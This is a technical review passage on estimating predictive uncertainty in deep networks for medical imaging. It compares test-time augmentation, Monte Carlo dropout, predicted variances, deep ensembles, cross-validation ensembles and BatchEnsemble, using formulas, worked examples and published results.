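Test-time augmentation runs the same fixed network once on each of several copies of a scan, altered by small changes in brightness, contrast, blur or rotation, and measures the spread of the outputs. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, credit Ayhan and Berens with proposing this in 2018 as a way to estimate heteroscedastic aleatoric uncertainty. For segmentation, each rotation must also be reversed in the output so that the pixels line up again, as in *Analyzing Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Drusen Segmentation* (2021), a study of deposits under the retina.

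*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes this spread as sensitivity to changes that should not affect the answer. It is therefore useful near a faint boundary, where a slight change in contrast can move the predicted edge. But the method captures only part of the aleatoric uncertainty, because a network that has learned to ignore such changes will have almost no spread even if the reference values are very noisy.

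The changes also must not alter the true answer. Enlarging a body scan by 5% in each direction increases every volume by about 16%. A network that correctly measured the fat volume in the enlarged scan would give a higher value, and the method would count the difference as uncertainty.

### The spread of answers and the scatter of true values

A predicted variance estimates how far reference values scatter around the prediction, while the dropout spread estimates how much the prediction changes with the network's parameters. Suppose the training set contains thousands of blurred scans of average-sized people. Every plausible network might predict 3.4 litres for another such scan, because that is the average reference value for these scans, while the individual reference values vary by 0.4 litres. The dropout spread would then be close to zero, although the typical error would be 0.4 litres.

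Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the variance of a new observation therefore includes a noise term. If $\hat y_t$ is the answer from pass $t$ and $\bar y$ is the average, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2.$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance, and the rest is the variance of the passes. Without $\tau^{-1}$, the result is roughly a confidence interval instead of a prediction interval. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 litres for the passes and 0.15 litres for the noise, the "95%" interval from the passes alone is ± 0.10 litres and would contain only about 46% of new reference values. The correct interval is ± 0.31 litres.

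The NLL compares each predicted variance with an actual squared error, but ordinary dropout training never compares the spread of the passes with an error, so nothing in training makes the spread match the size of the errors in litres. $\tau^{-1}$ is also the same for every scan, so it can't represent heteroscedastic noise.

### Combining them, with an example where they disagree

A network with dropout and two outputs gives both estimates. Each pass $t$ produces a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$. Tanno, Worrall and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Image Quality Transfer with CNNs*, combine them as

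$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^2 - \hat\mu^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

This is the law of total variance, by which the variance of a mixture is the average variance within its parts plus the variance between their means. The predicted variance replaces the constant $\tau^{-1}$, so the noise can differ from scan to scan. Kendall and Gal developed the same combination at about the same time.

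The invented numbers below show four passes on two scans. One is a blurred scan of a person with a common build, and the other is a sharp scan of a person whose build is rare in the training set.

| | Blurred scan, common build | Sharp scan, rare build |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means (litres) | 3.45, 3.40, 3.35, 3.40 | 5.1, 5.6, 4.8, 5.3 |
| Predicted variances | 0.14, 0.18, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.008, 0.012, 0.009, 0.011 |
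| Average predicted variance | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Variance of the means | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| 95% interval from predicted variance alone | ± 0.78 | ± 0.20 |
| 95% interval from dropout spread alone | ± 0.07 | ± 0.57 |
| 95% interval from both | ± 0.79 | ± 0.60 |

A reader with time to check only one of these scans would choose the blurred scan if ranking by predicted variance, and the scan of the person with the rare build if ranking by dropout spread. Either method used alone gives a dangerously narrow interval for one of the scans.

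In real networks, the predicted variance for a rare build is itself an extrapolation, so it could be too high or too low. Dropout can fail here too, since all the passes share most of their weights and may all give the same wrong answer.

### Tanno and colleagues' diffusion MRI study

Tanno and colleagues applied the combined method to diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Their networks performed super-resolution, predicting an image with twice the resolution in each direction from a coarse one. They describe the larger set of experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (2019).

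They trained on scans of 16 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of high-quality brain scans. They blurred and downsampled these scans to create the coarse inputs. One network predicted the mean and another the variance. Both used variational dropout, which multiplies units or weights by Gaussian noise and learns the amount of noise from the data. This makes each network close to a Bayesian network. At test time they ran 200 passes.

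On 16 new people from the same project, the RMSE (in units of $10^{-4}$ mm²/s) was:

| Network | Inside the brain | At the brain's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 6.21 | 13.61 |
| Predicted variance only | 6.14 | 15.47 |
| Variational dropout only | 6.19 | 13.41 |
| Both | 6.12 | 13.59 |

The predicted variance slightly reduced the error inside the brain but increased it by 14% at the edge. Tanno and colleagues attribute this to loss attenuation. Adding variational dropout eliminated this increase. The gains were larger for a richer description of the diffusion signal, where using both methods cut the error inside the brain by 15%. The predicted variance also made that model less sensitive to bad training values. When Tanno and colleagues stopped removing outliers, the error inside the brain rose from 2.29 to 3.43 without a predicted variance, but only from 2.00 to 2.26 with one.

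They then tested whether the combined uncertainty could be used to find voxels with large errors. They chose a threshold on the training subjects and applied it to scans from a second project, with a different protocol and a wider age range. The threshold caught 96% of the voxels with large errors. It also flagged many voxels without large errors, so the 96% alone overstates how useful the warning would be.

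One volunteer had a benign brain cyst, a structure missing from the training data. Inside the cyst, the predicted variance was low because the fluid is uniform and easy to sharpen, but the variance between passes was high compared with elsewhere. The actual error was low, so the variance between passes marked an unfamiliar structure that the network happened to handle well. That variance was still small in absolute terms, and the predicted variance made up most of the total variance.

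Tanno and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. With variational dropout, the spread between passes shrank as the training set grew, as a measure of parameter uncertainty should. With ordinary dropout at a fixed rate, the most common form of Monte Carlo dropout, the spread stayed about the same, which is a serious weakness. They suspect that the preset rate largely determines the spread. A network set to drop one unit in ten does so however many scans it was trained on.

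These experiments measured how useful the uncertainty estimates were more than how accurate they were. Tanno and colleagues explain in the journal version, *Uncertainty modelling in deep learning for safer neuroimage enhancement* (2021), that they chose this focus because the true uncertainty is usually unknown.

### An early comparison in segmentation

Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, compared several methods on the same two tasks, outlining brain tumours on MRI (100 training and 160 test subjects) and skin lesions on photographs (2,000 training and 600 test images). Every method used a U-Net, a standard segmentation network.

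- **Softmax entropy.** This is the uncertainty already contained in the class probabilities of an ordinary network, so it costs nothing extra.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** They ran 20 passes, with either light dropout throughout the network or heavy dropout in selected places.
- **Predicted variance.** The network predicted a variance for its logits, using Kendall and Gal's loss.
- **An ensemble.** Ten networks each trained on a different 90% of the data.
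- **Auxiliary networks.** An extra network learned to predict where the segmentation network makes mistakes.

One measure was the overlap between the uncertain region and the region the network got wrong, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no overlap. Most methods scored about 0.43 on both brain tumours and skin lesions. On tumours, dropout scored 0.433, barely more than the 0.432 for softmax entropy, which takes almost no extra computation. The predicted variance scored only 0.054 on tumours and 0.058 on skin lesions.

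The comparison was uneven because Jungo and Reyes used different measures of uncertainty. For dropout and the ensemble, they computed the entropy of the final class probabilities, but for the predicted variance, they used the variance of the logits directly. When a pixel's two logits are nearly equal, the model is almost undecided between the classes, yet the logit variance can be tiny. The result is a good reason not to use logit variance as an error map, but it has little bearing on regression, where the model predicts the variance of the measurement itself.

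They found that calibration was good over all voxels together but often poor for individual patients, and this finding applies more widely. Predictions were underconfident for about 28% of the tumour cases and overconfident for 32%, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total. For skin lesions, the figures were 46% and 18%. The different methods tended to be wrong about the same subjects, so changing the method would not have helped much. The ensemble ranked best overall, and the auxiliary networks did about as well as the other methods while leaving the original network unchanged.

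### Comparisons from 2026

*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) tested dropout, test-time augmentation and ensembles on four datasets. It measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below use the variance of the answers as the uncertainty.

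| Dataset | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | Augmentation, 6 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (retinal vessels) | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| FIVES (retinal vessels) | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Kvasir-SEG (bowel polyps) | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

With the same number of passes, augmentation beat dropout in all 24 main comparisons. Dropout improved with 50 passes and overtook augmentation on FIVES. The ensemble was significantly better than augmentation on FIVES and ISIC, but significantly worse on DRIVE, which had only 16 training images. Augmentation beat ordinary class probabilities in seven of nine settings, but only by a small margin. Class probabilities were also hard to beat in the study by Jungo and Reyes.

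*PULSE* (2026), a study of networks that turn one medical image into another, tested a predicted variance, which Maganti and Gowda did not. In soft tissue and bone, the Gaussian variance had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the actual error, and both dropout and an ensemble ranked errors better. This was mostly because the minimum variance was so high that almost every predicted variance equalled it, and the intervals covered 98.9% of values. The poor ranking is therefore mainly evidence about that setting. A histogram of the predicted variances would show the same fault in any other network.

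Dropout can also appear useless because of how it is implemented. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compared methods for detecting three eye diseases in more than 242,000 retinal photographs. Fifty dropout passes changed accuracy and calibration very little. But they had frozen the large pretrained part of each network, and the dropout they describe was in the small final layer, so little could vary between passes. Maganti and Gowda found that using dropout only in the final layer substantially understates what the method can do.

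Augmentation had much larger effects in the retinal study, improving some results and worsening others. Jebeli and colleagues measured the average error rate as they set aside more of the uncertain images. With a general-purpose network, using augmentation instead of the ordinary class probability to estimate uncertainty cut this rate from 0.126 to 0.052 for macular degeneration but raised it from 0.167 to 0.184 for diabetic eye disease. With a network pretrained on retinal photographs, averaging over the altered images also made the predictions worse, lowering the AUROC for detecting macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810. Someone who uses augmentation only to estimate uncertainty may therefore want to keep the prediction from the unaltered image.

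All these comparisons concern segmentation, classification or whole images, so they are weak evidence about which method is best for predicting a single number such as fat volume. They still suggest starting with the method that needs the least computation. The table compares the methods by how much computation they need.

| Method | Passes per scan | Changes to training | Uncertainty targeted | Typical failure |
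|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 1 | A variance output and the NLL | Aleatoric: scatter of reference values | May stay low on unfamiliar scans; too small after overfitting |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6 to 200 in these studies | None if the network already uses dropout | Epistemic: dependence on parameters | Intervals too narrow without a noise term; spread depends on the dropout rate |
| Bayesian network | Many | A distribution for each weight and a KL term | Epistemic, plus aleatoric if it also models noise | High cost; a crude approximation to the posterior |
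| Test-time augmentation | 6 to 20 in these studies | None | Part of the aleatoric: sensitivity to chosen image changes | Misses noise in reference values; some changes alter the true answer |
| Dropout with predicted variance | 200 in Tanno and colleagues' study | Dropout, a variance output and the NLL | Both | A wrong size in either part carries into the total |
| Auxiliary network | 1 through each network | An extra network trained on the main one's errors | Likely errors, without separating their causes | Underestimates errors if it learns from cases the main network has memorised |

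## Building and combining a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data, each trained from different random starting weights. The networks share no weights, whereas the predictions from Monte Carlo dropout all come from one trained network and depend largely on the same weights. If the ensemble is made of mean-variance networks, their predicted variances estimate the noise, and the differences between their predicted means show how much the prediction varies from one training run to another.

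Researchers had long averaged the predictions of several networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, studied these ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty. They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needed few changes to ordinary training code. They also doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, because people often fix the dropout rate without regard to the training data. Experiments by Tanno and colleagues later supported this doubt.

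### The recipe

1. Design one mean-variance network and use the Gaussian NLL as its loss.
2. Make several copies, five by default, and give each its own random starting weights.
3. Train every copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the cases differently for each.
4. Run all the copies on a new scan and combine their means and variances.

The loss in the first step should be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The NLL has this property. Squared error depends only on the predicted mean, so minimizing it does not train the network to predict the variance. The usual loss for classifiers is already a proper scoring rule, so a classification ensemble needs no extra output, and averaging its members' class probabilities is enough to combine them.

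Every copy in a deep ensemble is trained on all the data, whereas many earlier ensembles, such as groups of decision trees, trained each member on a bootstrap sample. This sample is drawn at random from the training set, with replacement, until it is as large as the original, and it contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Some kinds of model need different samples to make their members differ, but neural networks differ anyway because they start from random weights. In the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, bootstrap samples made the results worse.

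They also proposed an optional step called adversarial training. For each training case $x$ with loss $\ell$, it creates a slightly altered copy,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range. This moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss. The network then trains on both versions with the same reference value, which should make its predictions smoother around the training cases. The extra step improved the classification of handwritten digits but brought no significant gain on the regression data. On one regression data set, it even raised the average NLL of a single network from −5.65 to −4.08. There is little reason to include it by default.

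Five networks take five times as much computation to train as one, although they can train in parallel on separate machines. A new scan needs five passes, fewer than the 50 or 200 in some of the dropout studies. Langner and colleagues used ten networks for body composition.

### Combining the means and variances

The ensemble treats its $M$ networks as equally plausible. Its predicted distribution is therefore a mixture of $M$ Gaussians with equal weights:

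$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}\big(y;\ \mu_m(x),\ \sigma_m^2(x)\big).$$

The mean of the mixture is the average of the means, $\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m$. To get the variance, we use the fact that any variance equals the average of the squared values minus the square of the average value. For a single Gaussian, the average squared value is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$, so for the mixture it is the average of these sums. Subtracting $\mu_*^2$ gives

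$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

This is the same formula as for dropout with a predicted variance, with separate networks in place of the random passes.

Here is an invented example in which five networks estimate a person's visceral fat.

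| Network | Predicted mean (litres) | Predicted variance | Squared distance from the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **4.7** | **0.05** | **0.02** |

The total variance is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, so the standard deviation is about 0.265 litres. The 95% interval is 4.7 ± 0.52, or about 4.18 to 5.22 litres.

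Computing an interval for each network and averaging the endpoints makes the combined interval too narrow, because the averaging ignores how much the networks' predictions differ. In this example, it gives about 4.26 to 5.14 litres.

The interval also assumes that a single Gaussian describes the mixture well, which is reasonable when the means are close together, as they are here. But if three networks predicted 4.0 litres and two predicted 6.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula would give 4.8 ± 1.96 litres. The centre of that interval is very unlikely under every network's prediction, though the large variance would still be a good reason to look at the scan.

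The means of five networks also give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. By the approximation used earlier for dropout passes, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 35% with five networks and 24% with ten. This error matters most when ranking scans by disagreement alone. It matters less for the total variance, because the predicted variances often make up most of it and are less affected by the number of networks.

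### Why the total can be too large

For any reference value $y$, the error of the average prediction is related to the errors of the individual networks by an exact identity:

$$(\mu_* - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

If the person's reference value is 4.6 litres, the five squared errors average 0.03, while the squared error of the ensemble is 0.01. The difference, 0.02, is the variance of the five means. An ensemble's squared error is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members, and the reduction is largest on the scans where the members disagree most.

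The same identity implies that the ensemble's stated variance can be too large. Suppose each network's predicted variance matches its average squared error on new scans like this one. The ensemble's expected squared error is then 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, but the formula adds the disagreement instead of subtracting it and gives 0.07. If the errors were Gaussian, the "95%" interval would contain the true value about 99.7% of the time.

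In practice, overfitting often makes the predicted variances too small. The added disagreement makes up for some of this, but not necessarily by the right amount, so the total needs checking on held-out data like any other predicted variance.

### The first benchmark results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression data sets, none of which contained images. They took the dropout results from Gal and Ghahramani's paper. The networks were tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

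| Data set | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |

The ensemble had a lower NLL on eight of the ten data sets and nearly the same NLL on the other two. On Energy, its NLL was lower by 0.61, which means that it typically gave the true value about 1.8 times as high a probability density.

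However, much of this advantage comes from the predicted variance, because the dropout networks used one noise level for all inputs. On Energy, a single mean-variance network reached an NLL of 1.61, so the predicted variance can explain 0.38 of the 0.61 improvement and the other four networks only 0.23. On a ship-engine data set, one network did as well as five. The benchmark is good evidence for the whole method, but weaker evidence that an ensemble beats dropout when both predict a variance.

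The ensemble's RMSE was higher than dropout's on eight of the ten data sets, although the margins of error were wide on the small ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training with the NLL instead of squared error. Their additional results support that explanation on Energy, where an ensemble trained with squared error had an RMSE of 1.61, but contradict it on Yacht, where the squared-error ensemble had an RMSE of 2.78 and the NLL ensemble 1.58.

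They also trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. Dropout still gave some letters very confident labels. The ensemble's probabilities spread more evenly across the classes as it grew. The same happened when they trained networks on photographed house numbers and tested them on photographs of objects.

### Why different random starts produce useful disagreement

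A large network can fit its training data in many different ways. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, so the starting weights largely determine which solution it reaches. Networks trained from different starting weights give similar answers where training data are plentiful, because the loss penalises them all for the same errors there. Their answers can differ on an unusual scan, where the training data do not constrain them.

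The networks in an ensemble need to make different predictions, and different weights don't guarantee this. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared networks by their predictions. Networks trained from different random starts behaved like distinct solutions, while those taken from a single training run, or sampled from the region around it, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Fort et al. suggest that this is why ensembles often do better than Bayesian neural networks, since common approximations to the posterior tend to cover only the region around one solution.

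*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes these solutions as basins, which are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss, and notes that ensemble members reliably end up in different ones. It also cites an earlier finding that, after an early point in training, copies of a network tend to stay in connected regions of low loss even if they see the remaining data in different orders. This matters in medical imaging because training often starts from a network pretrained on other images. If all five copies start from the same pretrained weights, they may disagree less than five networks with fully random starts, so the variance of the means may be too small.

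Random starts also leave out part of the epistemic uncertainty, because all the members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same patients, and a different sample of patients would have produced different networks. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters in classification. They created many versions of each training set by giving the cases different random weights, and trained a whole ensemble on each version. This separated the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to random seeds, which control the networks' starting weights and the shuffling.

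| Data set | Training cases | Data part relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| ISIC 2016 (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 |

The seeds contributed more than the data in all four cases. An ordinary deep ensemble also ranked the test cases almost exactly as the seed part did, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. However, the data part was largest on the skin lesions, which were the only medical images and had by far the smallest training set. The skin-lesion networks were also small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained features, which may reduce the effect of the seeds, so the comparison does not isolate training set size. Even so, a deep ensemble trained on a few hundred patients probably understates its epistemic uncertainty by more than one trained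 on many thousands.

Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This makes sense if the new data are of the same kind, but neither a bigger ensemble nor more of the same data helps with people whom the training set excludes, such as those with knee implants in the UK Biobank experiments.

### Why the gains shrink as the ensemble grows

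The error of each network has a part that all the networks share and a part that depends on its random start. Let $c$ be the average square of the shared part and $v$ the variance of the individual part. If the individual parts are independent, averaging $M$ networks gives an expected squared error of

$$c + \frac{v}{M}.$$

Averaging two networks removes half of $v$, averaging five removes 80% and averaging ten removes 90%. Adding networks does not reduce $c$, which includes noise in the reference values and any bias that all the networks learn from the same data.

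The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues show this pattern.

| Networks | NLL | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 0.867 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 19.1% |
| 10 | 0.789 | 18.7% |

The formula is for squared error, but it fits these NLL values well. It predicts that five networks achieve 89% of the improvement from ten, and the actual figure is 88%. Extending the curve suggests that even an unlimited number of networks would lower the NLL only to about 0.77.

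Five members is therefore a sensible default for accuracy. A larger ensemble makes more sense if the variance of the means will itself be used, such as to rank scans for review, because adding members keeps making the estimate of that variance more precise.

### Why disagreement alone is not enough

A common method is to train several ordinary networks with squared error and use only the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. Like dropout without a noise term, this leaves out the scatter of the reference values. In the example with five networks, the variance of the predictions alone would give a nominal 95% interval of ± 0.28 litres. If the total variance of 0.07 were correct, this interval would contain only about 70% of reference values.

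Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found an even larger shortfall when they used five networks trained on squared error to predict the release year of songs. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values. Doubling the ensemble size did not solve the problem on the other data sets either. On Boston housing prices, the NLL was 17.28 with five such networks and 10.61 with ten, compared with 2.55 for a single mean-variance network.

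In a more recent test from forestry, *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) used satellite data to estimate the amount of plant material above ground in part of the Colombian Amazon. The reference values came from a laser instrument in orbit. They trained two ensembles, each with five networks of the same design, one using squared error and the other using the Gaussian NLL, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. A buffer separated the test areas from the training areas.

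| | Expected for a Gaussian | Squared-error ensemble | NLL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Within 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| Within 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| Spread of standardised residuals | 1 | 10.26 | 1.76 |
| Variance explained ($R^2$) | – | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Training time (seconds) | – | 928 | 1,435 |

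Learning the variance corrected most of the overconfidence and did not reduce accuracy. The NLL ensemble's intervals were slightly too wide at one standard deviation but too narrow at two and three. It had more very large errors than a Gaussian distribution would produce, so no single rescaling of its uncertainties could correct all three intervals.

Young and Keshav preferred a network that also receives nearby laser measurements as input. Its standardised residuals had a spread of 1.00, and it trained in about a tenth of the time. However, its coverage at one standard deviation was 79.1%, which was further from the target than the ensemble's. They conclude that the NLL is necessary but not sufficient for good intervals. Their network has no obvious counterpart for body scans, because a new patient has no nearby measurements of the same quantity.

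Predicted noise and disagreement also complement each other in classification. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, trained networks on ImageNet to predict the noise in their class scores, including the tendency of similar classes to be confused with each other. One ordinary network had an NLL of 0.943. Predicting the noise lowered it to 0.898, and an ensemble of four ordinary networks lowered it to 0.877. An ensemble of four noise-predicting networks lowered it to 0.79, a larger improvement than the other two combined, and raised accuracy from 76.1% to 79.5%. The ordinary networks trained for half as long as the noise-predicting ones because longer training made them worse on the validation set.

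### When a cross-validation ensemble passes for a deep ensemble

Many medical imaging groups already have several trained networks from cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out for testing. nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself for each data set, does this by default and averages the five networks' predictions to segment new images. Groups that use it can therefore measure how much the networks disagree without training or running any more of them.

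These networks form a cross-validation ensemble, not a deep ensemble. Each was trained on only 80% of the data, and the members may disagree because one of them never saw the few examples of a rare structure. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) checked 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025 for this confusion. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation ensembles.

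Kirscher and colleagues then compared a cross-validation ensemble with a deep ensemble, using five networks in each and the same nnU-Net settings. They chose three data sets in which several experts had outlined the same images: pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina. Each cell in the table shows the score for the cross-validation ensemble, then the score for the deep ensemble, both multiplied by 100.

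| | GoldAtlas | CURVAS | RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 19 pelvic MRI scans | 89 abdominal CT scans | 749 retinal photographs |
| Experts per image | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Overlap with the agreed outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Failure-detection score (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
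| Match with expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

The calibration result is the strongest. The deep ensemble had a significantly lower calibration error on all three data sets, by 7% to 13%, and also did better on a second measure that concentrates on the edges of structures. This may be partly because its members had 25% more training data. A third ensemble, with different random starts but the same 80% of the data for every member, would have separated the effect of the extra data from that of the random starts.

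The evidence on failure detection is weaker. The failure-detection score is the average segmentation error as the most uncertain cases are progressively removed. It was lower for the deep ensemble in every comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The score also falls when the segmentations improve. On GoldAtlas, the average error fell by more than the score did, so that result does not show that the deep ensemble ranked its failures better.

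The cross-validation ensemble's uncertainty matched the disagreement between experts better than the deep ensemble's on CURVAS and RIGA, but only by about one point out of 100 on each data set. Kirscher and colleagues recommend the cross-validation ensemble for studying ambiguous outlines and the deep ensemble for calibration and failure detection, though such a small advantage is a weak reason to choose a method. Neither kind of ensemble was consistently better on images from new hospitals or with unusual disease.

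A cross-validation ensemble has two advantages. Its members disagree partly because they trained on different patients, an effect that Jain and Bates found deep ensembles miss. The ensemble measures this effect only roughly, because with five folds, any two members share three quarters of their training cases. Cross-validation also provides a prediction for every case from a network that did not train on it, which is useful for checking the predicted variances. However, each of these predictions comes from one network, so the check does not cover the disagreement between members, which the ensemble adds to the variance on new scans.

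All of these results are for segmentation, so the differences may be larger or smaller for a network that predicts a volume in litres. A report on any ensemble should still state whether its members trained on the same cases.

### Cheaper substitutes

BatchEnsemble tries to get the benefits of several networks for little more than the memory of one. All members share a large weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $k$ has only three small vectors of its own: $r_k$ rescales the layer's inputs, $s_k$ rescales its outputs, and $b_k$ shifts them. For an input $z$, the member computes

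$$z' = \phi\big((W^\top(z \odot r_k)) \odot s_k + b_k\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and $\phi$ is the layer's activation function. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,536 numbers. Five members together need only about 3% more than one ordinary layer, while five separate networks need five times as much. The members' means and variances combine by the same formula as in a deep ensemble.

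Whether this works seems to depend on the kind of data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with ten members on five tabular datasets and two time series. BatchEnsemble generally matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and both usually did better than dropout.

The two methods differed more when the test data included unfamiliar cases. For California house prices, scaled from 0 to 1, Blørstad and colleagues moved the cases with the most extreme values of two important inputs from the training set to the test set. The average variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.386 in the deep ensemble, but only to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble. The deep ensemble's variance was therefore a clearer sign of unfamiliar cases, but it overestimated the error more. Both methods had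 an RMSE of about 0.18, a squared error of about 0.03, while the total variance was 0.417 for the deep ensemble and 0.111 for BatchEnsemble. On a small diabetes data set, neither method's variance changed much.

Results on images are much less encouraging. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on small photographs. Its accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images were about as good as those of one ordinary network, and worse than those of a deep ensemble. On handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and predictions. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across the whole image, make it hard for the members to become different. They acknowledge that this can't explain the result on digits, which came from a network without convolutions.

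BatchEnsemble is therefore a risky replacement for a deep ensemble on medical images. A developer can detect the worst failure by checking the variance of the members' means on validation scans. If it is close to zero even on the scans with the largest errors, the members are probably nearly identical.

A more basic objection is that the same computation might be better used on one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a larger single network could match an ensemble's gains in accuracy, uncertainty and robustness to changed data. Disagreement between members did little to improve the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. For both ensembles and single networks, performance on unfamiliar data depended mostly on performance on familiar data.

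This seriously challenges the idea that ensembles have a special ability to detect inputs their training did not prepare them for, but it is a weaker argument against using one to measure body composition. A larger mean-variance network still gives only a predicted variance, and finding out how much its predictions depend on the training run requires a second run. The larger network also has to fit in the memory of one processor, which can be difficult with three-dimensional scans. It needs a new design that trains well, whereas an ensemble reuses one that already works.

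A fair comparison between an ensemble and a single larger network uses the same total computation and the same predicted variance output for both, and measures their NLL and coverage on held-out patients. If the larger network does as well, the ensemble is worth using only if someone will use the disagreement between its members.

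## Whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts can be read separately

The total variance of a deep ensemble is the sum of the average predicted variance and the variance of the members' predicted means. Many papers call these the aleatoric and epistemic parts. If the names are right, a hospital could respond to a large aleatoric part by taking a better scan, and to a large epistemic part by asking an expert or collecting more training data.

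The formula holds for any set of predicted means and variances, including wrong ones, so it does not show that the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are right. Experiments are needed to test whether the average predicted variance follows the noise in the data, and whether the disagreement between networks follows gaps in what they have learned.

### Adding noise and removing data

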